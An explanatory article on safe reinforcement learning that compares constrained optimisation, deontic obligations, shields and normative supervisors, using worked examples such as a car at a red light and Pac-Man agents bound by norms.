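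Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how often this happens. An agent trained with PPO and an ordinary multiplier had a violation rate of 68% during training in one simulated driving task and 81% in another. With the two extra terms, the rates were 62% and 72%. Their own update rule, which also estimates disturbances from policy changes and noise, reduced the rates to 42% and 47%. The improvement depended on the learning algorithm. With one alternative to PPO, the new rule reduced the rate in the second task only from 75% to 71%.

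Their method starts with a looser limit, close to the agent's initial cost, and gradually tightens it. This avoids sudden jumps in the multiplier, but it allows violations at the start by design. Trained agents could still exceed the limit. In a simulated swimming task, their final violation rates were 12% to 14% with the new rule and 28% to 38% with the older one.

Constrained Policy Optimization, introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, was an early attempt to keep agents within or close to the limit throughout training. Each update seeks the small policy change that most improves the return while keeping predicted violations within the limit. The predictions are approximate, so the agent can still exceed the limit slightly. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), methods of this type kept high rewards but became less safe in complex tasks, and methods with multipliers were the safest overall.

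Stronger guarantees need prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts with a cautious policy that already meets the limit. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over at once. For example, with a limit of 5 and a cost so far of 2, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 2.5, but not one with 3.5. The agent practises riskier behaviour only in a learned simulation, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over.

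Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the environment changes smoothly, and that the program correctly estimates its uncertainty. In their simulated tasks with altered dynamics, theirs was the only method that stayed within the limit every time. They also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres. It eventually earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

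In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents with several objectives. If the program is given a policy that stays strictly below every limit, every policy it runs will, with high probability, stay within the limits. If it has to find such a policy first, the total amount by which it exceeds the limits during training stays below a constant, however long training lasts.

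In these papers, "zero constraint violation" means that the expected cost never exceeds the limit. A delivery car that takes route A on a quarter of its trips has zero constraint violation in this sense, although it regularly breaks the norm. The theorem of Li, Shu and colleagues also doesn't cover an absolute prohibition, where the limit is zero, because it requires a policy with a cost strictly below the limit and no policy can have a cost below zero.

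### An obligation in place of the number

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), Makarova and Abbas replace the limit on the number of violations with an obligation in deontic logic, the logic of what agents ought to do. In one of their examples, a robot must have a probability of at least 0.85 of avoiding a hazard until it reaches its goal. Such an obligation limits the probability that a trip includes any violation, so a trip with ten violations counts the same as a trip with one.

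Some everyday norms fit well with a limit on violations. Makarova and Abbas describe a care robot that should serve breakfast after the shower "on most days". They acknowledge that an exact threshold can seem arbitrary, but argue that engineers can often derive one from the failure rates of a system's parts.

In their logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever its best actions bring about, where the best actions are those with the highest expected value. An obligation therefore implies a second, hidden reward, and the agent maximises its task reward only among the policies that maximise the hidden one. This has the same structure as ranking a norm above the task, but the designer writes a formula instead of constructing the hidden reward.

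The algorithm begins with a policy that meets the obligation and then goes through the states one at a time:

1. It calculates the probability of fulfilling the obligation from each state under the current policy.
2. It works out how that probability would change with each available action, and keeps the actions that reach the threshold.
3. It switches to the kept action with the highest task value, if this improves on the current one.

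The algorithm stops when no switch improves the policy. Makarova and Abbas prove that the resulting policy meets the obligation and that no single permitted switch would improve it. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require several switches at once. The algorithm got stuck this way in a test with six states. When it sometimes chose among the kept actions at random, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

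The proof also seems to have a gap, because the algorithm checks each state separately. Suppose a robot has a 0.9 chance of reaching a junction safely and is certain to avoid the hazard from there, which satisfies a threshold of 0.85. A higher-reward action at the junction, with a 0.86 chance of avoiding the hazard, passes the check, but it lowers the chance for the whole trip to 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77, which is below the threshold. Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies in their tests, and a designer would need to do the same.

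The method also requires known transition probabilities and considers only deterministic policies. If the delivery car needed at least a 0.75 probability of completing its trip without a violation, the best policy would still take route A a quarter of the time and earn 5.5 points on average. This method could choose only route B, which would earn 4.

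## How does a shield block violations, and what does it guarantee?

A shield makes a forbidden action unavailable to the agent, whereas penalties, rankings and limits leave it available and change what the agent gains by taking it. Blocking an action only at the moment of the violation is often too late, because an earlier, lawful action may already have made the violation unavoidable. Most of the work in building a shield goes into finding those earlier actions so that it can block them too.

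### Stopping for a red light

Suppose a car is moving at 3 cells per step towards a red light and must not cross the stop line. On each step it can keep its speed or brake. Braking lowers the speed by one before the car moves, so from speed 3 it moves 2 cells, then 1, then stops, using 3 cells in total. It needs 1 cell to stop from speed 2 and none from speed 1.

When the car is 5 cells from the line, keeping its speed doesn't break the norm, because the car moves 3 cells and is still 2 cells short. But it then needs 3 cells to stop. Even if it brakes on every step from then on, it moves 2 cells up to the line and then 1 cell across it. A filter that checks only the current step lets the car keep its speed, and two steps later every action breaks the norm.

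A shield has to block keeping speed at 5 cells. If the car brakes there, it has 3 cells left at speed 2 and needs only 1. At speed 3, the shield works like this:

| Distance to the line | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cells or more | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 to 5 cells | Blocked | Allowed |
| 0 to 2 cells | Too late | Too late |

These entries come from the safe set, the largest set of states in which some action keeps every possible next state inside the set. To find it, a program starts with all the states in which the car has not crossed on red. In each round, it removes the states where no action is sure to lead to a state that remains. The first round removes speed 3 at 0 or 1 cells and speed 2 at 0 cells, because the car crosses the line even if it brakes. The second round removes speed 3 at 2 cells, because braking there leads to speed 2 at 0 cells, which the first round removed.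 There is nothing to remove in the third round, so the program stops.

The safe set has to be the largest set with the required property because smaller ones can be useless. A set containing only states where the car is stationary also has the property, but a shield built from it would never let the car drive.

### From a formula to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a general method for learning agents. The designer supplies a specification in temporal logic and an abstract model of the environment. The specification must be a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. "Never cross on red" qualifies, and so does the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset. A duty to reach the market "eventually" does not, because the merchant can always fulfil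 it later.

A program then builds the shield in four steps:

1. It translates the specification into an automaton, which keeps track of the relevant history.
2. It combines this with a second automaton, the abstract model, which describes what can follow each action. The model needs no rewards or exact probabilities.
3. It treats the result as a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses how to act. The agent wins if it never violates the specification. The states from which it can win against every possible environment form the safe set.
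4. In each state, the shield allows the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the safe set.

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can reach 99 before the agent may close it again, and at 94 litres it could reach 100. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that is not in the specification. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

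The abstract model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the norm. In a driving simulation, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed during training, while one without a shield was still crashing when training ended.

### Offering actions or correcting them

A "preemptive" shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. At 5 cells from the red light, the list contains only "brake". The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this approach action masking and notes that masking methods don't carry over easily to continuous actions, such as steering angles, which a shield can't list one by one. For these, it proposes converting the agent's output into an action within the safe range.

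A "post-posed" shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. This also works for an agent that has finished training and can't take a list of safe actions as input. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, Alshiekh and colleagues' agent learned from screen images alone, while the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers from the simulator. The shield prevented the submarine from running out of oxygen and from surfacing too early, with no loss of performance.

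For the same specification and model, both designs block the same actions. They differ in what the agent learns from a blocked action.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

An agent with a shield commits no violation at any step, in training or in use, if four conditions hold:

- The agent starts in the safe set.
- The model includes everything the environment can do.
- The labels are correct.
- The specification forbids everything the designer wants to forbid.

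The agent provably stays in the safe set because it starts there, every allowed action keeps it there, and every state in the set has at least one allowed action. This holds even if the agent acts at random or expects a large reward for running the light, but the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it has to. For every blocked action, there is some environment that fits the model in which the agent might violate the specification no matter what it did afterwards. A less precise model fits more environments, so the shield has to block more actions.

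Each condition can fail. If someone switches on the car at speed 3 when it is 2 cells from a red light, it will cross the line even with a shield. The condition on the starting state is the easiest to check, because it concerns only the moment the shield takes over.

Errors in the model are harder to detect. If the road is wet and braking takes effect only after the car has moved, the car needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop from speed 3. A shield built for dry roads lets the car keep that speed when it is 6 cells from the light. After the move, only 3 cells remain, so the car can't stop in time and runs the light. The designer can add wet roads to the model, but a shield that can't tell wet roads from dry ones must always assume the road is wet. It then stops the car from keeping its speed at 8 cells or fewer, instead of 5.

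The model also has to describe how the light changes. If a green light can turn red without warning, the shield must prevent the car from keeping its speed at 3 to 5 cells from a green light too. If the light always shows amber for one step before red, and crossing on amber is lawful, this restriction is unnecessary because the car can either stop or cross in time from any distance. The guarantee then holds only if every light shows amber before turning red.

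In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the agent wins the game as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. If a traffic light skipped amber once, the shield would therefore block nothing for the rest of the run. A designer who wants protection to continue has to add a fallback.

Wrong labels, such as a red light reported as green, can disable a shield without any such surprise. For this reason, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) drops the strict division into safe and unsafe actions. It combines the agent's policy with uncertain sensor readings, making the agent less likely to take an action that is probably unsafe. This can reduce violations when the sensors are unreliable, but it doesn't rule them out.

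A shield enforces exactly what its formula states. If the formula for a red light forbids only driving straight, the shield will allow an unsafe right turn.

### When some risk is unavoidable

In an environment with chance events, an ordinary shield blocks any action that could lead out of the safe set, however unlikely that is. If every car trip carries some risk of a collision, the shield blocks every trip. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed shields that allow some risk.

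For each action, a program computes the probability of a later violation, assuming that the agent makes the safest possible choices from then on. The shield allows the action if

δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 2%, the shield allows risks up to 4%, and if the safest has a risk of 30%, it allows risks up to 60%. The threshold is relative so that the agent always has at least one action left. It also means that the shield sets no fixed upper limit on risk.

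This design gives up the guarantee. Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability, because each calculation assumes safe choices afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. At each choice, it can take a harmless action or one that adds its own 10% risk. If the agent chooses safely afterwards, the risky action has a total risk of 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%. This is less than twice the minimum of 10%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows the action both times. An agent that takes it twice has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, which would exceed a designer's 20% limit even though the shield allowed each action.

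Jansen and colleagues tested their shields in Pac-Man, where a violation meant getting caught by a ghost. They limited the shields to a ten-step lookahead to save computation. The table shows the results over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
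| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

With four ghosts, the shielded Pac-Man agent was caught in every game, though the shield kept it alive longer and so raised its average score from −129 to 340. Three or four ghosts can surround Pac-Man, and ten steps of warning are not enough to prevent it.

A shield can guarantee a limit on total risk, but Heck and colleagues prove that it then has to block some acceptable policies. Suppose each trip takes a car to one of two junctions with equal probability, and the car can drive down a closed street at either one. The designer allows a violation on at most half of all trips, so a policy that uses the closed street at only one junction is acceptable, but a policy that uses it at both is not. At the left junction, the shield cannot observe what the car would have done at the right one. Blocking the closed street may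 therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing it at both junctions lets the car violate the norm on every trip. This conflict arises for any limit above 0 and below 1. At a limit of 0, an ordinary shield prevents all violations and allows every policy that commits none.

Heck and colleagues' solution is to build a shield gradually. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. A program then goes through a record of the agent's past choices and adds each one to the allowed set, provided that even the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. In a simulated power-management task with a limit of 5%, an agent trained without regard to safety had these results:

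| Shield | Risk of a violation | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% |
| Ordinary shield | 0% | 77.1% |
| Fixed extra risk allowed per action | 47.9% | 100% |
| Built from past choices | 5.0% | 84.8% |

The gradual method stayed within the limit and blocked less than the ordinary shield. The result depends on the order of the record, because allowing a risky choice early can leave too little of the limit for a more useful choice later.

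The agent can also specify in advance how it will use its allowance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a "violation budget", the probability of a violation that it is still allowed. Before each step, the agent divides this budget among the possible next states. In the example with two junctions, a car with a budget of 50% could assign 100% to the left junction and 0% to the right one, which averages 50%. The shield then allows the closed street on the left and blocks it on the right. Because each state's budget accounts for the risk allowed in the others, the shield can allow every policy that meets the limit. However, the learning problem becomes larger, because the agent has to choose both an action and a way to divide its budget.

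### Writing the conditions by hand

All these shields need a model of how the environment behaves, but *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't. The designer writes a formula for each action, stating when the agent may take it. The formulas refer only to the present and the past, using operators such as "in the previous step" and "since". In the water tank example, the agent may open the valve only if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve has been closed for long enough.

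The program only needs to store which parts of each formula were true one step earlier, not the agent's whole history, so the number of extra inputs to the agent grows in proportion to the length of the formulas. Building a shield can take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification.

Without a model, however, the designer has to find the number 93, and also the right distance for the red light. At speed 3, the car should keep its speed only if the light is at least 6 cells away, since the car moves 3 cells and then needs 3 more to stop. If the designer writes 3, the stopping distance, the mask allows the car to keep its speed 5 cells from the light, and the car runs it. The mask's guarantee holds because the agent followed the mask, but the agent still broke the norm. Varricchione and colleagues also assume that the formulas never forbid every action at once.

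For every shield, there is provably a mask that blocks the same actions. But the proof constructs the mask from a finished shield and gives it access to the state of the shield's environment model. This shows that a mask can express the right conditions, but not how a designer would find them without the shield.

Masks work best when the violation is a single act that the designer can name. For example, the party robot from the work on restraining bolts must not serve alcohol to minors or serve a guest twice. A formula for the "serve" action is enough, because nothing the robot does earlier can force it to serve a drink. In Varricchione and colleagues' experiment, robots trained with a restraining bolt committed a median of 164.5 violations, while the mask prevented any from the start. For a moving car or a filling tank, earlier actions can make a violation unavoidable, so a model is much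 more useful.

### Environments that are too large to solve

The number of states in a model multiplies with every moving object. If each of five cars can be in any of 100 positions, there are 10 billion combinations, and a program that computes the exact safe set has to account for all of them.

Leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety can reduce the number of states. Jansen and colleagues' model of a Pac-Man maze had about 10¹² states instead of 10⁵⁰, mainly because it ignored which food pellets were left. That was still too many to solve at once, so they treated each ghost separately and ignored those that couldn't reach Pac-Man within ten steps. For agents that can't observe the full state, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel.

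Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield while the agent is running, so they don't have to analyse situations that never arise. For example, a warehouse robot driving down a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. In the meantime, a program works out where the other robots could be by then and how risky each direction would be over the next k steps.

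This saves a lot of computation, but the agent may arrive before the calculation is finished, so it needs a harmless option such as waiting. The limited horizon can also let the agent enter a state where every action is risky. At 5 cells from the red light, a program that looks two steps ahead finds no violation if the car keeps its speed, because the car crosses the line on the third step. At speed 10, the program would need to look ten steps ahead. To choose a suitable k, the designer therefore has to know beforehand how long the agent needs to reach safety.

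### Environments that nobody has modelled

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate them from data, but small samples are misleading. If an action has caused no accidents in 100 trials, its estimated risk is zero, yet the 95% confidence interval for the true risk extends to 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without an accident, the upper end falls to 0.04%.

The shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses such intervals and assumes the worst probabilities within them. If all the intervals contain the true values, every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit. In their experiments, the researchers required 95% confidence that all the intervals were correct at once, so each one had to be wider than in the example above.

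The tests covered three simulated tasks, including Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often exceeded the risk limit when samples were few. The cautious shields stayed within it and earned more reward as the data increased, but with too little data the intervals were so wide that the program could not build a shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 games, averaged over three training runs, so the main evidence that the shields are safe is the proof.

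Data alone can't support an absolute prohibition, because no number of accident-free trials proves that an accident is impossible. The designer has to supply further knowledge. If the designer knows which transitions can occur, they can rule out all others from the start. If they know only the smallest probability that a possible transition can have, a large enough sample lets them rule out transitions that never appeared, with high confidence but not certainty.

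Other methods, such as the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learn or revise the model while the agent trains. Heck and colleagues note that a learned model can provide provable safety only if its accuracy is formally guaranteed. Collecting the data can also be dangerous. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which is harmless in a simulator but would require running red lights on a real road.

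## How does a normative supervisor decide which actions are allowed?

Like a shield, a normative supervisor removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, but it needs no model of how the environment behaves. It can also work with definitions, exceptions and priorities that are awkward to write as a temporal-logic formula.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the idea in 2021 as an add-on for agents that have already finished training. A longer paper by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested it with eight sets of norms. Before each action, the system goes through five steps:

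1. The agent passes on its current state and the actions available to it.
2. A translator turns the state into facts, such as "the light is red", and the norms into logical rules.
3. A theorem prover, a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules, derives what is obligatory or forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions. If one action is obligatory, it removes all the others.
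5. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

If no action is left after step 4, the supervisor returns the least bad ones instead.

### Rules that other rules can defeat

In classical logic, a conclusion stays valid however many facts are added later. Norms don't work like this, because a new fact can bring an exception into force. The supervisor therefore uses defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can defeat another. Here is a version of the red-light norm with seven rules:

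| Rule | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If an object is within a metre, turning is not safe | Strict |
| 2 | Turning is safe | Defeasible |
| 3 | If the light is red, proceeding is forbidden | Defeasible |
| 4 | If proceeding is forbidden, going straight is forbidden | Defeasible |
| 5 | If proceeding is forbidden, turning right is forbidden | Defeasible |
| 6 | If the light is red and turning is safe, turning right is permitted | Defeater |
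| 7 | If a police officer signals to stop, turning right is forbidden | Defeasible, stronger than rule 6 |

A strict rule has no exceptions, while a defeasible rule holds unless there is evidence against it. A defeater can block a defeasible rule's conclusion but can't establish one of its own, which makes it suitable for permissions. Rules 4 and 5 come from counts-as norms. Going straight and turning right both count as proceeding, so a ban on proceeding also bans both of them.

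Suppose the light is red, nothing is near the car, and the car can stop, go straight or turn right. To find out whether turning right is forbidden, the prover goes through three stages:

1. It looks for an argument in favour of the ban. The light is red, so rule 3 forbids proceeding, and rule 5 then forbids turning right.
2. It looks for counter-arguments. Rule 1 does not apply because nothing is nearby, so turning is safe by rule 2. Rule 6 therefore applies and attacks rule 5.
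3. It looks for a stronger rule that defeats the counter-argument. Only rule 7 could do this, and there is no police officer.

The ban on turning right fails. Nothing attacks rule 4, so going straight remains forbidden. No rule forbids stopping. The supervisor therefore passes "stop" and "turn right" to the car, which takes whichever has the higher Q-value.

If a cyclist is within a metre of the car, rule 1 overrides rule 2, so rule 6 no longer applies and turning right is forbidden. If the way is clear but an officer signals to stop, rule 6 applies but rule 7 defeats it, so turning right is again forbidden. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out that defeasible rules and defeaters can express exceptions, exceptions to those exceptions, and so on.

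A small change to the rules can have a large effect. If rule 5 were strict, the permission would have no effect. If rule 6 were an obligation that outranked rule 5, the car would have to turn right at every red light where turning was safe. If the designer forgot to rank rule 7 above rule 6, the ban would fail and the car could turn despite the officer. Rule 2 is a risky default because if the labelling function misses the cyclist, the prover will conclude that turning is safe.

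### Connecting norms to actions

The vegan norm forbids eating ghosts, but Pac-Man has no "eat" action, so further rules must specify which moves count as eating. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one cell of the cell Pac-Man would enter. The one-cell margin is necessary because the ghost moves too, and Pac-Man can't predict where. For example, if a scared ghost is two cells north of Pac-Man, the supervisor blocks north because both could enter the cell between them.

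Unlike a shield, these definitions look only one step ahead, and the designer has to write them by hand.

The original supervisor applies a ban on a general concept to each action that counts as an instance of it, as in rules 4 and 5. Neufeld later showed that this fails for obligations. Suppose a merchant under attack must negotiate, and both unloading its goods and singing count as negotiating. Applying the obligation in the same way makes each action obligatory. Since the merchant can take only one action at a time, each obligation forbids the other action. The rules then contradict each other, even though either action would satisfy the norm.

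Neufeld solved this by changing the test. The program adds the proposed action to the facts, and the prover derives what follows. The action is a violation if something is obligatory and the prover can't derive that it holds. If the merchant sings, the prover derives that it is negotiating, so the obligation to negotiate is met. If the merchant fights, the prover can't derive this, and the supervisor counts a violation. This test lets designers write counts-as norms in their natural direction, from the action to the concept.

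### Tests in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues ran their main tests in the 20 × 11 maze with two ghosts. They trained an agent on 250 games without any norms, so it learned to hunt scared ghosts. They then attached the supervisor and ran 1,000 games with each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
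| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, and stay off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, and stay out of whole areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

With the supervisor enforcing the vegan norm, the agent ate about 97.5% fewer ghosts and won almost as many games as before. An agent that another group had trained to avoid ghosts performed similarly, eating 0.03 ghosts per game and scoring about 1,269.

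Pac-Man still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. The researchers examined the records of these violations and found that Pac-Man had no compliant action available. In nearly every case, he was in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Moving either way could mean eating a ghost, and so could standing still, because a ghost might walk into him. The only other case, which occurred once in 2,000 games, was a dead end with a ghost at its entrance. Neufeld and colleagues proved that no other position in this maze leaves Pac-Man without a compliant action under the vegan norm. Two ghosts can't block every exit from a cell that has three or four.

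Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without breaking any of the rules as written. If he and an ordinary ghost enter a power pellet's cell on the same step, the game makes the ghost scared before it determines who eats whom. The ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so the supervisor allows it. A more detailed definition of eating could cover this case, but the designer would first have to know about it.

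### The private road

The last two rows of the table show how an agent can fail when norms interfere with a plan it has already learned. In the last row, winning was impossible because the forbidden areas contained food that Pac-Man needed. In the row above, he could have won without touching a power pellet, yet he lost 86% of his games.

Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. The ban on power pellets created four new places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man. The agent's Q-values also didn't take the ban into account, so when the supervisor blocked the best move, the second-best was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then stood still until the situation changed, and sometimes a ghost caught him first.

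Neufeld illustrates this problem with a self-driving car whose planned route runs along a private road that it is not allowed to enter. The supervisor blocks the car only when it reaches the entrance, so the car has to turn back. Suppose the private route takes 10 minutes, the fastest lawful route takes 14, and the private road begins 8 minutes from the start. The car drives 8 minutes to the entrance, 8 minutes back and 14 minutes along the lawful route, so the trip takes 30 minutes instead of the 14 it would have taken if the car had accounted for the norm when planning.

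A car without a route planner could do even worse and never arrive. If it follows fixed Q-values, driving towards the private road still has the highest value at the previous junction. Each time the supervisor stops it from entering the road, the car turns back to the junction and then drives to the entrance again.

Planning without the norms can also cause violations. In a later version of the example, Neufeld makes the street leading to the private road one-way. When the car reaches the private road's entrance, it can only trespass or reverse illegally. The supervisor allows the turn into the one-way street because the turn itself is lawful. A shield would block that turn, but only if it had a model of where the street leads.

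The lack of planning matters more in some environments than in others. In the large maze, the vegan supervisor hardly changed the share of games won. In the 5 × 3 maze, it prevented every violation but cut wins from 68.5% to 46.6% and the average score from 442 to 25. The smaller maze probably leaves Pac-Man fewer ways around a blocked cell.

Neufeld answers the objection by also training the agent with the norms, using norm-guided reinforcement learning. The car then learns to avoid the private road from the start of its journey, and the supervisor can remain in place to catch violations that the training didn't prevent. In the small maze, this combination raised the win rate to 86.3%.

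Alcaraz makes the same criticism of the supervisor and adds that the agent can't predict what will follow from a forbidden action. Without a supervisor, a car trained only on its task learns how long trespassing and reversing would take, but not which of them would lead to further violations. Sometimes a minor violation now is better because obeying would make a worse one unavoidable later. The supervisor prevents that choice because it always removes forbidden actions when a permitted one exists.

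Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, therefore uses norms to give feedback during training instead of filtering actions. Programs representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The outcome determines whether the agent has violated the norm, and the agent learns to predict future violations alongside future rewards. This lets the agent plan, but it again has to learn from its violations.

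### Norms that depend on the past

The supervisor normally reasons only about the present state, but it can store facts about earlier events. Neufeld and colleagues used this for a norm that lapses after its first violation. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once he has eaten one, the fact "violated" remains stored for the rest of the game and triggers a defeater that permits him to eat more.

In 1,000 games under this norm, Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with only 43 ghosts eaten under the ordinary vegan norm. The researchers suggest that the extra rewards from permitted ghosts led the agent to learn behaviour that got it trapped more often. This explanation is plausible and would be another reason to include norms in training, but the difference between 43 and 55 is small enough to be chance.

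Neufeld acknowledges that the supervisor can't handle obligations with a temporal structure, such as the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset, so stored facts don't replace the automata that restraining bolts use.

### Violation reports

Q-values combine everything an agent has learned into one number per action. If an agent trained with a penalty breaks a norm, a prover can confirm afterwards that the action was a violation, but the Q-values don't show why the agent learned to take it.

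Whenever no compliant action exists, the supervisor saves a report with the time, the state of the environment, the possible actions and those it selected as least bad. The prover also logs which rules applied, which did not, and which were defeated. For the car at the red light, an engineer could see that rule 6 had defeated rule 5 because no object was within a metre. If a cyclist was in fact there, the error is in the labels rather than the norms.

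These reports can help a designer improve the norms. In an early test of the vegetarian norm, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games. After studying the records, Neufeld and colleagues identified four places in the maze where he might be unable to comply, and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. Adding this norm did not require retraining the agent. Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games, but a drop from one to none is too small to show that the new norm worked. When the team repeated the test over 1,000 games with a better-trained agent, he ate no blue ghosts with or without the new norm.

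The reports explain only the supervisor's part of the decision. They show why turning right was permitted, but not why the car chose it over stopping. That choice depends on the Q-values.

### The cost of reasoning at every step

Defeasible deontic logic is quick to compute because the time needed grows only in proportion to the number and length of the rules. Neufeld and colleagues also kept the rule set small, rarely above 50 rules, by generating only the definitions relevant to the current positions. On a laptop, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most. When no action complied, scoring the alternatives took another 46 milliseconds on average.

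That is fast enough for Pac-Man, but a car at 100 km/h travels 2.7 metres in 97 milliseconds. Running the prover throughout training would also add about six hours over 20 million steps, at 1.1 milliseconds per step.

Neufeld removed most of this overhead by doing the reasoning in advance. The prover's result depends only on the action and the labels that appear in the norms, so an action gets the same result in any two states with the same relevant labels. A program can therefore go through every combination of labels and actions once, count the violations in each, and save the results in a table. The agent then looks up the result during training or use.

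The pacifist merchant's norms refer to only two labels, "in a dangerous area" and "under attack", which gives four combinations for each action. Building the table took 484 milliseconds. The table reduced the time for norm-guided training by about 99.5%, and within the first 500 episodes it had saved more time than it took to build.

The method works less well when the norms refer to many labels, because each additional label doubles the number of combinations. Ten labels give 1,024 combinations per action, and thirty give over a billion. Many of these may never occur, but the program needs a way to identify which ones it can skip.

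The choice of labels can therefore matter more than the number of norms. If Pac-Man's norms refer to exact positions, there are more than 10 million ways to place him and two ghosts on a 20 × 11 grid, before counting which ghosts are scared. If the labels record only whether a scared ghost is within reach of each of his five actions, there are 32 combinations. The designer also has to rebuild the table whenever the norms change.

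## What does an agent learn when its actions are blocked?

A car that learned its route without a norm may keep driving back to the same forbidden road. Training it with the shield or supervisor already in place can prevent this, but only if the car learns from each blocked attempt. What it learns depends on how the designer records those attempts. When the agent proposes one action and the shield carries out another, the learning algorithm can update its estimate for either action or both.

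### Recording a blocked action

Suppose a car is moving at speed 3, five cells from a red light, and the shield allows only braking. The car's Q-table gives 40 for keeping its speed and 30 for braking. The car therefore proposes to keep its speed, but the shield makes it brake. Braking brings a reward of −1 and leads to a state worth 40, so with γ = 0.9 the step is worth −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes four ways to record a step in which the agent's action is blocked. The table shows the car's Q-values after one blocked attempt, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a penalty of 20 where one applies.

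| What the program updates | Keep speed | Brake | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 30 | Keep speed |
| Only the replacement | 40 | 32.5 | Keep speed |
| The proposed action, with the replacement's result | 37.5 | 30 | Keep speed |
| The proposed action, with that result and a penalty | 27.5 | 30 | Brake |
| Both, with the penalty on the proposed action | 27.5 | 32.5 | Brake |

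If the program updates only the estimate for the replacement action, the car learns the value of braking, but its estimate for keeping its speed stays at 40 however often the shield blocks that action. If the program credits the proposed action with the replacement's result, both estimates eventually settle at 35. This is correct as long as the shield is on, because the car brakes whichever action it proposes, but the car has learned that keeping its speed at a red light is as good as braking.

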